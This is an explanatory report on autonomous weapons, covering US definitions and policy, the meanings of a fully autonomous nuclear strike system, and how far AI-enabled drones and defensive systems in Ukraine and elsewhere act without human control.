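# Autonomous weapons today and the disputed forecasts of a fully autonomous nuclear strike system

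## What "autonomous" means for a weapon and for a nuclear launch

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had a few such weapons for decades, chiefly fast guns that protect ships from missiles, and drone makers in Ukraine and elsewhere are now building more. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that any of them lets a machine alone decide on a launch. Seven have publicly promised, in varying terms, to keep people in control of that decision.

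Analysts have published conflicting forecasts of whether that restraint will last. They disagree partly over facts and politics, and partly because writers use the word "autonomous" for steering a missile, choosing a gun's target and deciding to begin a nuclear war. A machine could do any one of these without the others.

### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine, such as a thermostat or a landmine, gives a fixed response to an input that its designers foresaw. An autonomous machine works out its own steps towards a goal in conditions that its designers did not individually specify, as a driverless car does when it finds a way around a closed road. The difference is one of degree, and engineers have not agreed on where automation becomes autonomy.

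A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. A naval gun with a 1980s computer can pick out a missile and shoot it down using simple rules about speed and direction. A modern machine-learning program, by contrast, may only provide decision support, such as sorting photographs for an analyst who makes every choice. A machine "decides" to act only in the sense that its output triggers the action without a person having to approve it first.

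Weapons policy depends mostly on which job has passed from a person to the machine, rather than on how sophisticated the machine is. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets the department's rules for developing, testing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its glossary describes an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets an operator has selected.

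An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", which the glossary defines narrowly. One particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but all tanks of a certain model do not. The department's policy excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon, even though a mine attacks without further human action.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the US policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. In the commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the original drafting group, treats the January 2023 version as the first major update. The central definition hardly changed. The 2023 version shortened "human operator" to "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person,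 as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, an order to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required yearly reviews after that, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked how the department would limit them if the new text shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

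### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses a different set of terms, based on the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the war in Ukraine, gives the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, a person must choose or approve each target before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person approves the attack or is ready to stop it.

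These terms match the Pentagon's fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised one has a human on the loop. The word "autonomous" matches least well because the Pentagon uses it for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so an "autonomous weapon" in an American document may still have a human supervising it.

US policy does not forbid such weapons either. The 2012 directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports widespread confusion on this point. The 2023 revision did not add either rule. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the glossary does not define "appropriate". The review process is a firmer constraint.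 Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can say little about how strictly the process works because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

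The loop terms describe a person's place in the process, not how much that person contributes. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or more than one a minute, and people still validate the targets. If tired analysts approve the suggestions without checking them, the machine is effectively choosing the targets even though a human is formally in the loop. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it matters at least as much for nuclear warning as for drones.

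### One drone and one gun

A small attack drone of the kind both armies fly in Ukraine can find its way to the front by comparing the ground below with stored images when jamming has made satellite navigation useless. The operator watches the video, sees a truck and marks it. If jamming then cuts the radio link as well, onboard software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, a step called terminal guidance.

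The drone navigated and finished the attack by itself, but an operator chose the truck. The Department of Defense would class it as semi-autonomous, because the glossary allows terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has selected. According to The Cipher Brief, most of the systems in Ukraine still keep a person in or on the loop and use autonomy for navigation, terminal guidance or avoiding collisions.

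If the operator instead sends the same drone to a square on the map with orders to hit any tank of a certain model, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, because the orders specify a type of target and nobody picked the particular tank it hits. The airframe and camera are the same, and much of the software may be too.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many US warships, has the opposite mix. The crew steers the ship, so the gun does no navigation. In automatic mode, the radar detects an incoming missile, the computer checks whether the missile's speed and path make it a threat, and the gun fires, all within seconds. The crew can stop it, so they are on the loop. In another mode, the gun waits for an operator to approve the shot, which puts a human in the loop.

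The Pentagon exempts guns of this type from its senior review, along with other supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. The same reasoning about speed applies to Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone built to destroy other drones without a person approving each interception.

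### The authority to launch and the system that carries the order

These terms are of limited use for describing a nuclear missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile flies for about half an hour without anyone steering it, and it can't be called back. Hardly anybody calls it an autonomous weapon, because people chose its target and launched it.

For a drone or a gun, the main issue is who picks the target. Nuclear planners pick targets long before any war, so who decides to fire matters more. The Pentagon's definitions handle that decision badly, and a nuclear launch clearly needs its own terms. The glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate the "timing of when to fire", provided that an operator has selected the targets. Read literally, that would make a computer "semi-autonomous" even if it launched a whole arsenal on its own, as long as the targets came from a human-written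 war plan. The definition was surely not meant to cover this case, and the US separately promises in its nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop.

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once headed the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people confuse the two. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. NC3 is the means of performing these functions: the sensors, links, procedures and people that inform and carry out nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3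 systems.

Suppose a satellite detects the flare of rocket engines. A ground station receives the signal, officers check it against radar, and the president joins a conference over a secure line. The president decides to retaliate, and a coded message goes out to submarines and missile crews. The satellite, ground station, secure line and coded message are all part of NC3, but only the president has the authority to decide. An engineer could replace much of the equipment used before and after that decision with software without changing who has that authority.

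That separation is less clear in a crisis than in theory, because a president can judge only the information the system provides. Shanahan's larger worry is that AI in intelligence tools far outside the nuclear system could influence how a leader understands the situation without the leader knowing it. A machine can therefore strongly influence a launch decision without any authority to order a launch.

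Other nuclear states may not define these terms as the United States does. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of the technical command system, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure. It also finds that one government may equate "human control" with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording on human control but mean different systems. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records no agreed definitions of how states may use AI in nuclear operations.

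### Three meanings of "a fully autonomous nuclear strike system"

"Fully autonomous nuclear strike system" can mean an autonomous delivery vehicle, automatic retaliation under set conditions, or an autonomous decision to launch. These differ in what people have decided before the machine takes over.

An autonomous delivery vehicle is a nuclear weapon that steers itself after people have ordered its launch. For example, a president might order a strike on a naval base by an uncrewed torpedo. The torpedo would cross an ocean in a week, out of radio contact, changing course to avoid patrols, and explode in the harbour that planners had assigned to it. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the closest real project. Because people chose to attack and chose the target, the weapon is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's test. But it would strike a week after the order, compared with half an hour for a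 missile, and if the war ended on the third day, there may be no way to call it off.

In conditional automatic retaliation, people switch on a system in advance, and it fires if set conditions are met. For example, a government that fears a surprise attack on its capital might activate a computer during a crisis to monitor for nuclear explosions on national territory and check whether the high command still answers. If there are explosions and the command has been silent for thirty minutes, the computer sends the launch codes. This would guarantee a second strike, which is retaliation by a state that has already been hit. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the closest historical case.

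Such a system resembles pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, but a machine cannot hesitate as a subordinate might. It is also closer to automation than to autonomy, because people wrote the rule and the machine only checks whether the conditions hold. That check requires sensors and simple logic, not modern AI. The main danger is a false reading, such as when an earthquake and a failed cable together look like the destruction of the capital.

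An autonomous launch decision is one in which a machine determines that nuclear weapons should be used and acts on this without human approval. For example, an AI system might analyse satellite pictures, intercepted messages and troop movements, conclude that a rival is about to attack, select a strike from the available plans and transmit the order. It would do so before any missile had been launched, weighing the evidence itself because nobody had specified in advance which combination of signs would justify a war.

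Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before it arrives, could be either automatic retaliation or a machine's own judgement. A computer that fires whenever radar and satellites both detect more than a hundred incoming missiles is applying a condition that people set, whereas one instructed to fire if it believes an attack is real has to judge. The time pressure is the same and the result might be too, but in the first case people could at least debate beforehand whether a hundred was the right number.

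Forecasts of an autonomous nuclear strike system differ partly because they concern different items on this list. Progress on delivery vehicles depends mostly on engineering and budgets. Conditional retaliation has been technically feasible since the Cold War, so its adoption depends on whether a government would want it and trust it. An autonomous launch decision depends on the quality of machine judgement and on leaders' willingness to give up a power they guard closely. Two analysts can therefore make compatible forecasts that appear to conflict, if one writes that autonomous nuclear weapons are nearly here and means a torpedo, while the other writes that no state will ever build one and means a machine that takes the president's place.

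## What weapons in use today do without a human

Most AI-equipped weapons now in combat do some of their own flying, but a person still picks the target. Drones in Ukraine most often act alone during terminal guidance, the final approach to the target. The weapons that do pick their own targets, a few of which are decades old, mostly shoot at incoming missiles or radars. There is much less evidence that a drone has hunted down soldiers without a person choosing the target, and most of it comes from one man's account of a test in 2024.

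### One drone attack, from launch to strike

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes such an attack in detail. Kateryna Bondar wrote it from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and her data end in 2024. The systems she describes include the VGI-9, which drone makers told her was among the most widely used targeting systems, and a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The module's camera and small computer board together cost $50 to $100. Both systems go on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching video from a camera on the nose.

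The VGI-9's pilot enters a PIN before launch. The targeting function will not start without it, so a captured drone is less useful to the enemy. The pilot then flies the take-off manually. Automatic take-off was still one of the later steps in The Fourth Law's development plan.

On a short flight the pilot also does most of the navigating. An FPV pilot finds the way by looking at the ground, so losing satellite signals matters less than losing the radio link that carries the video and the steering commands. The VGI-9 displays the quality of that link. When jamming starts to disrupt it, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a mode that doesn't navigate but holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

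Long-range drones do more of the navigating themselves. Their computers match the ground below to stored images and follow a route, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints, that people plan beforehand to avoid Russian air defences.

Near the target area, the pilot searches the video, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and software can help with detection. A module from the firm ZIR System recognises infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from about a kilometre away. It also recognises civilian cars and minivans, but correctly labelling a minivan does not establish whether anyone may lawfully attack it.

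The pilot chooses the target. In a demonstration for CSIS, The Fourth Law's pilot saw a moving truck in the zoomed-in picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took over the controls. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept updating the truck's outline as it moved.

Once the drone has locked onto a target, it can finish the attack alone. A VGI-9 pilot can still adjust its course, for instance towards thinner armour, but only while the link survives. The drone then flies into the target and explodes without needing another command. It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weakest.

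A human therefore makes the last decision when the drone locks on to its target. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to arrive, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call it off in that time. For the uncrewed nuclear torpedo described earlier, the delay between the last human decision and the strike would be a week.

### Why jamming drove the change

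Drone makers automated the end of the flight first because that is where radio control fails most often. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

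Radio control has other weaknesses near the ground. A hill or a row of houses can block the signal as the drone descends. The video can also arrive two or three seconds late, according to CSIS. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at its position on the screen will aim behind it.

Foreign manufacturers ran into the same problem. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting opponents who did little jamming. The drone could not change frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio staff visited the country more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement that resists jamming and navigates without GPS.

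Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link. But the cable has drawbacks, as Euromaidan Press notes in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, and software that can finish the attack removes the need for one.

When jamming covers only the area around a target, the pilot can pick the tank before the drone enters that area, so the drone only has to steer itself the rest of the way. With wide-area jamming, if the pilot loses the video several kilometres out, before any target is visible, the drone is useless unless it can find a target itself. This creates a practical reason to let drones choose targets, even if no one prefers a machine's judgement to a person's.

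### The claimed test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer who heads the drone maker Aero Center, says his country has used fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers at least once. He made the claim at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised in London. Matthew Sparkes first reported it in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

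Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a defined area and attacked whatever their software recognised there. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, whom Tom's Hardware quotes in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Many later reports give an exact figure of two dead, which probably comes from that "couple".

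If this happened as he describes, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition, because people specified an area and the machines picked the targets in it. But this was the easiest version of the task. A drone programmed to destroy everything in a zone does not have to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a farmer, because whoever drew the zone has already made that judgement.

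Kokhanovskyy is the only named person who vouches for the test. His present company took no part in it, though he claims first-hand knowledge, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Nobody has released video of the attack or any other direct evidence, as Channel 24 points out in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The word "confirmed" in the opening line of Small Wars Journal's earlier item *Line Crossed?* (2026) is therefore too strong.

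The inspection afterwards is weak evidence even if it happened as he says. It is hard to tell from a piloted drone what killed the men and wrecked the truck, and artillery and ordinary drones were killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar every day in 2024. The date is also uncertain. Channel 24 and Glavcom both place the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a smaller counter-attack, or the date may be off by a year.

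Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. But he told the story at an embassy press event, where it would be odd to invent a breach of his own government's policy. The story is plausible, but nobody outside Ukraine can check it.

Under that policy, according to Glavcom, the government requires a person to identify and confirm the target, and allows AI in the stages before that. This makes more sense than accounts that describe the policy as a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, which can't be literally right because Ukrainian units use AI for terminal guidance daily. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, who had nothing to do with the test, gave New Scientist an account consistent with Glavcom's. Channel 24 reports that his unit's drones lock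 on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but never select and strike one without an operator.

The test may not be the first of its kind. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, although nobody confirmed any deaths. The test is new in that someone from the side that launched the drones has openly said they attacked autonomously.

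Nobody knows how the quadcopters compared with human pilots, and sending them out in this way risks hitting friendly troops or civilians, according to remarks by the technology site Ars Technica carried in UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. Anthony King of the University of Exeter told New Scientist that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, and more ethical. That would explain better than the rules alone why the test remained a one-off.

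### What is in general use

CSIS found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield at the end of 2024. AI had taken over some functions, such as recognising vehicles, following a target and steering the final approach, but no system routinely found, selected and attacked targets on its own. The recognition software was basic. AI-enhanced drones were also rare. The 10,000 that Ukraine began buying that year equalled about half a percent of its drone production.

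Loose use of the word "autonomous" makes weapons sound more advanced than they are. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often apply the word to any uncrewed machine. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack was a milestone in uncrewed warfare, but people operated the machines by remote control throughout.

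The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route on its own, but its final approach to targets more than 1,250 km away was mainly manual. One operator told CSIS that before a mission he receives a 15- to 20-page plan that lays out the attack minute by minute.

Euromaidan Press reached a similar conclusion more recently. It interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, and concluded that no weapon yet combines navigation, detection, selection and strike. Its interviewees differed somewhat on why. A developer who uses the name Walrus said that both sides already have the capability but rarely use it. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said that automatic decision-making is still missing.

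An autonomous weapon's "capability" may mean attacking any vehicle or reliably attacking the right one. Software that attacks any vehicle in an empty field is not hard to build, and according to CSIS, ZIR System's module could already fly without communications on a preloaded mission to find and destroy targets in a set zone. Software that reliably attacks the right vehicle is harder to build. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks still regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. Opponents also adapt. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews put tyres and new coats of paint on their aircraft, which could stop recognition software from matching them to stored images.

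The Bakhmut claim and the CSIS findings are compatible, because a test can work once in a carefully chosen place years before an army trusts the same technology in ordinary operations.

### Defensive weapons that fire under supervision

Machines in routine service have chosen targets for decades in one area, the defence of ships, bases and vehicles. The Phalanx gun described earlier is one example. The Aegis combat system on American destroyers and the Patriot air-defence battery both have an automatic mode for launching missiles at incoming threats. Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks, detects an approaching rocket by radar and fires at it faster than any crew could react.

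The people in charge of these weapons decide before an engagement whether to switch on the automatic mode, which directions to cover, and what speeds and flight paths count as a threat. They then supervise as the "human on the loop", although Trophy completes an engagement too quickly for supervision to have much effect.

These defences work because incoming missiles are fairly easy to recognise. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second, whereas a drone looking for soldiers has to distinguish its targets from civilians, prisoners, the wounded and its own side. Even so, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question that. A Pentagon advisory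 panel later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

Much of the automation in Ukraine's air defence is in detection, while people handle the engagement. Zvook, a network of microphones with AI software, can distinguish the sound of a cruise missile from that of a drone or a helicopter and usually puts the contact on officers' maps within 12 seconds. CSIS gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6 percent. Crews can keep their radars hidden by leaving them off until Zvook raises an alert.

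Gun turrets that aim themselves are also becoming more practical, and Kokhanovskyy's 64-drone battery would go further, defending against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. He says Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm its attacks too. This seems to conflict with the Octopus interceptor, which is meant to work without such approval, so either the rule has exceptions or officials interpret it differently for different weapons.

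### Loitering munitions and groups of drones

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that can circle over an area until there is a target to hit. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is the oldest well-known model and one of the most autonomous. It flies to an area, listens for radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches its stored list. Nobody approves the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

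A later Israeli model, the Harop, added a camera and an operator who can choose the target or call off the attack. It gave people more control mainly because the camera lets it attack many things besides radars, and someone has to tell them apart.

The manufacturer of Russia's Lancet advertised autonomous target identification, but Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security called those claims unverified, Breaking Defense reported after the first months of front-line testing. A separate analysis suggested that the Russians had turned off the Lancet's AI guidance. Advertised functions may not work, and even those that work in tests may be too much trouble for soldiers to use.

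Russia has tried again since then. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the BBC that Russian forces now use AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. "Target recognition" could mean that the drone confirms a target planners have assigned or picks one itself. Stepanenko's description of Russian practice, in which an operator sets the target and the drone pursues it, favours the first reading.

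Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 launches of Russian Molniya and Lancet drones in a single week, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet" drones*. It is unknown how many carried recognition software, so the count doesn't show how autonomous Russia's drones are.

The word "swarm" causes similar confusion. Journalists and soldiers use it for almost any large group of drones, but CSIS reserves it for drones that communicate, make decisions and adjust to one another. It found only small experiments of that kind in Ukraine. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has since supplied software that lets a few drones divide an attack among themselves after people have set the target. The ten quadcopters in the Bakhmut account may have been separate drones hunting in the same place rather than a swarm, since nothing in the account requires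 them to have exchanged information.

Coordination and target selection are separate abilities. A hundred drones can fly in formation while one person picks every target, and a Harpy operating alone can select its target without a human.

### The United States, China, Russia and Israel

All four countries have supervised defensive weapons in service. Their public claims differ most from their known use for offensive weapons. In the table below, "in service" includes weapons whose targets people select.

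| Country | In service | Tested or tried out | Announced or advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can fire automatically while a crew watches; guided munitions against targets that people select | Perdix, a 2016 flight of 103 small drones as one group; prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters | A production fleet of those jets, with people keeping the decision to use lethal force |
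| China | Automatic ship-defence guns; Harpy munitions from Israel | A group flight of 119 small drones in 2017; loitering munitions fired in numbers from a truck in 2020 | Uncrewed combat aircraft at air shows and parades, with little detail on how much they do alone |
| Russia | Automatic ship-defence guns; Lancet munitions; AI-equipped Molniya and Geran drones | AI guidance on the Lancet, which operators apparently turned off | More AI in Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles from 2027, according to Lee |
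| Israel | Trophy; Harpy and Harop; Iron Dome, whose computer predicts where a rocket will land | A coordinated group of drones in Gaza in 2021, which the military presented as a first in combat | Company software for running mixed groups of drones and ground robots |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. Outsiders know a good deal about Russian drones because Ukrainian engineers take apart the ones that crash. American and Israeli defensive systems have long combat records. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and most public knowledge of its newest systems comes from state media and sales displays, so they could perform better or worse than advertised.

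Sorting weapons by hardware is also becoming less reliable. According to Small Wars Journal, armed forces built their rules around buying fixed equipment, but a software update can now expand what that equipment does a week later. After an update, a drone that needed an operator to choose each target might no longer need one, and nobody could tell by looking at it from outside.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

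AI-assisted targeting was also used in the 2026 war with Iran, but only to support decisions made by people. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, distinguishes it from the Bakhmut test on this point. He writes that under current American concepts of operation, AI may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets, but a person keeps the authority to attack.

Suppose a program searches satellite pictures, marks a shape under a bridge as a probable missile launcher, and ranks it above forty other possible targets. An analyst compares the picture with other intelligence, a commander approves the strike, and a crew enters the coordinates into a missile. The program has strongly influenced the outcome, perhaps decisively, but it has not attacked anything and is connected to the missile only through those people. Because the missile flies to a place that a person selected, it is semi-autonomous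 at most.

These systems differ in what happens if the people involved do nothing. A target proposed by decision-support software stays on a list, and no weapon fires. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the quadcopters' attack would have gone ahead whatever anyone did after the switch to autonomous mode.

Decision support can still go badly wrong if people approve whatever the computer proposes. Mako's description of how the process is supposed to work isn't evidence of how carefully anyone checked individual targets in Iran. Even a careful reviewer can only reject bad suggestions, and can't correct a mistake about something that never reached the screen. For example, Ukraine's VEZHA, which streams drone video to analysts, uses AI to put feeds with a lot of activity first and feeds of empty fields last.

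Making targeting software part of an autonomous weapon would take little new engineering. Someone would have to connect its output to a launcher and remove the step where a person approves the strike. The recognition program could stay unchanged, with the same error rate, but any of its errors could then lead to an attack.

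## How fast military autonomy is advancing

By 2026 terminal guidance had become an ordinary product in Ukraine, cheap enough to fit to a disposable drone. Progress towards weapons that reliably choose their own targets is slower and much harder to measure. Most figures come from people who make, buy or command the weapons, and few are accompanied by test records that outsiders could check.

### Orders, deliveries and the share of drones

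Ukraine's 2024 order for 10,000 AI-enhanced drones shows that the army thought the software was worth buying in quantity. It doesn't show how many of the drones arrived or how often pilots used the software, and it excludes modules that reached the front by other routes. The Fourth Law, which makes one such module, told CSIS that dozens of drone makers were already fitting it, so AI-enhanced drones may have made up more of production than the half a percent estimated from the order alone.

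Newer official figures count types of system and companies, not individual drones. Danylo Tsvok heads A1, an AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry opened in March 2026. He said in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front and more than 200 companies were developing AI-enabled drones. A system with a dozen copies counts as much in the first total as one with 10,000. The company total doesn't show recent growth, because Euromaidan Press had already reported 200 or more in spring 2026.

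Evidence about Russia is vaguer. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist known as Flash, says Russian forces already make extensive use of new Geran and Molniya drones with onboard target recognition and terminal guidance. That fits Rob Lee's account, but "extensive" could mean hundreds of drones a month or thousands.

Price is a less likely obstacle to adoption than supply, the work of fitting the modules, or disappointing results at the front. In August 2026 the cheapest version of The Fourth Law's module sold for $150, so buying one for each of the roughly two million drones Ukraine built in 2024 would cost about $300 million. If modules improve hit rates as much as their makers claim, an army short of soldiers and drones would have good reason to spend that.

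### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Software that steers the final approach reportedly raises the rate to 70 or 80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement over a normal rate of 10 to 20 percent, but those ranges imply a 3.5- to eightfold improvement.

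The gain for an expert is smaller, between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Terminal guidance therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, and they can reportedly learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

CSIS also reports that a unit needs one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the hit rates, since a weapon that hits 12 percent of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average. But the same people may have calculated one figure from the other, so the match doesn't independently confirm either one.

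A more serious problem is that the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with modules, loses 40 to jamming or crashes before the pilot finds a target, and hits with 45 of the other 60. The module's success rate is 75 percent if the unit counts only drones that locked on, and 45 percent if it counts every launch. The 10 to 15 percent rate for ordinary drones refers to whole missions, but it is unclear whether the rate for guided drones does too.

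A "hit" can also mean that the drone reached the tank without destroying it. Commanders with only a few modules will probably save them for good pilots and large targets, which would make the modules look better than they are. A fair test would assign guided and unguided drones at random to the same pilots in the same sector. The CSIS figures come from interviews, not from such a test.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, wants standard benchmarks for the battlefield performance of AI-enabled drones. He sells modules for these drones and presumably expects his own to do well, but his request suggests that the industry lacks figures that buyers trust. The Strategist reports that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems earlier in the war and that not all of them worked.

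CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has increased from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that once had to lock on at the edge of a portable jammer's range can now do so well outside it. This is a useful gain even if the developers have exaggerated the range somewhat.

Figures for how well AI recognizes targets are easy to misread. Tsvok says AI detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware in roughly 2.2 seconds, but he is describing Vezha, a system that helps analysts watch drone video, not a computer on board a drone. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a model that identified Russian vehicles with "over 80% certainty". The percentages on his screen appear to be the model's confidence scores, which can be high even when its labels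 are wrong.

Neither figure includes false alarms. Suppose software scans an area with ten tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. If it detects 70 percent of the tanks and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, it will report seven real tanks and 20 false ones. An analyst could throw out most of the false ones, but a drone acting alone would attack them.

### From prototype to front line

Ukraine can put new designs into service quickly. It approved 140 designs and configurations of uncrewed aircraft in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. Fitting ZIR System's recognition module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Zvook, the acoustic warning network, needs about a week to gather enough recordings to recognise a new kind of drone, and then updates all its sensors remotely.

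Foreign companies have also moved fast when they could test in the war. The American firm Shield AI sent a small batch of its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft to Ukraine in early summer 2024. Later that year, a V-BAT got through a range test against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then launched one from 40 km behind the front. It flew a further 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. The aircraft already existed, company engineers were on hand, and people decided to fire, so the example shows how fast a company can adapt a product rather than invent an autonomous weapon.

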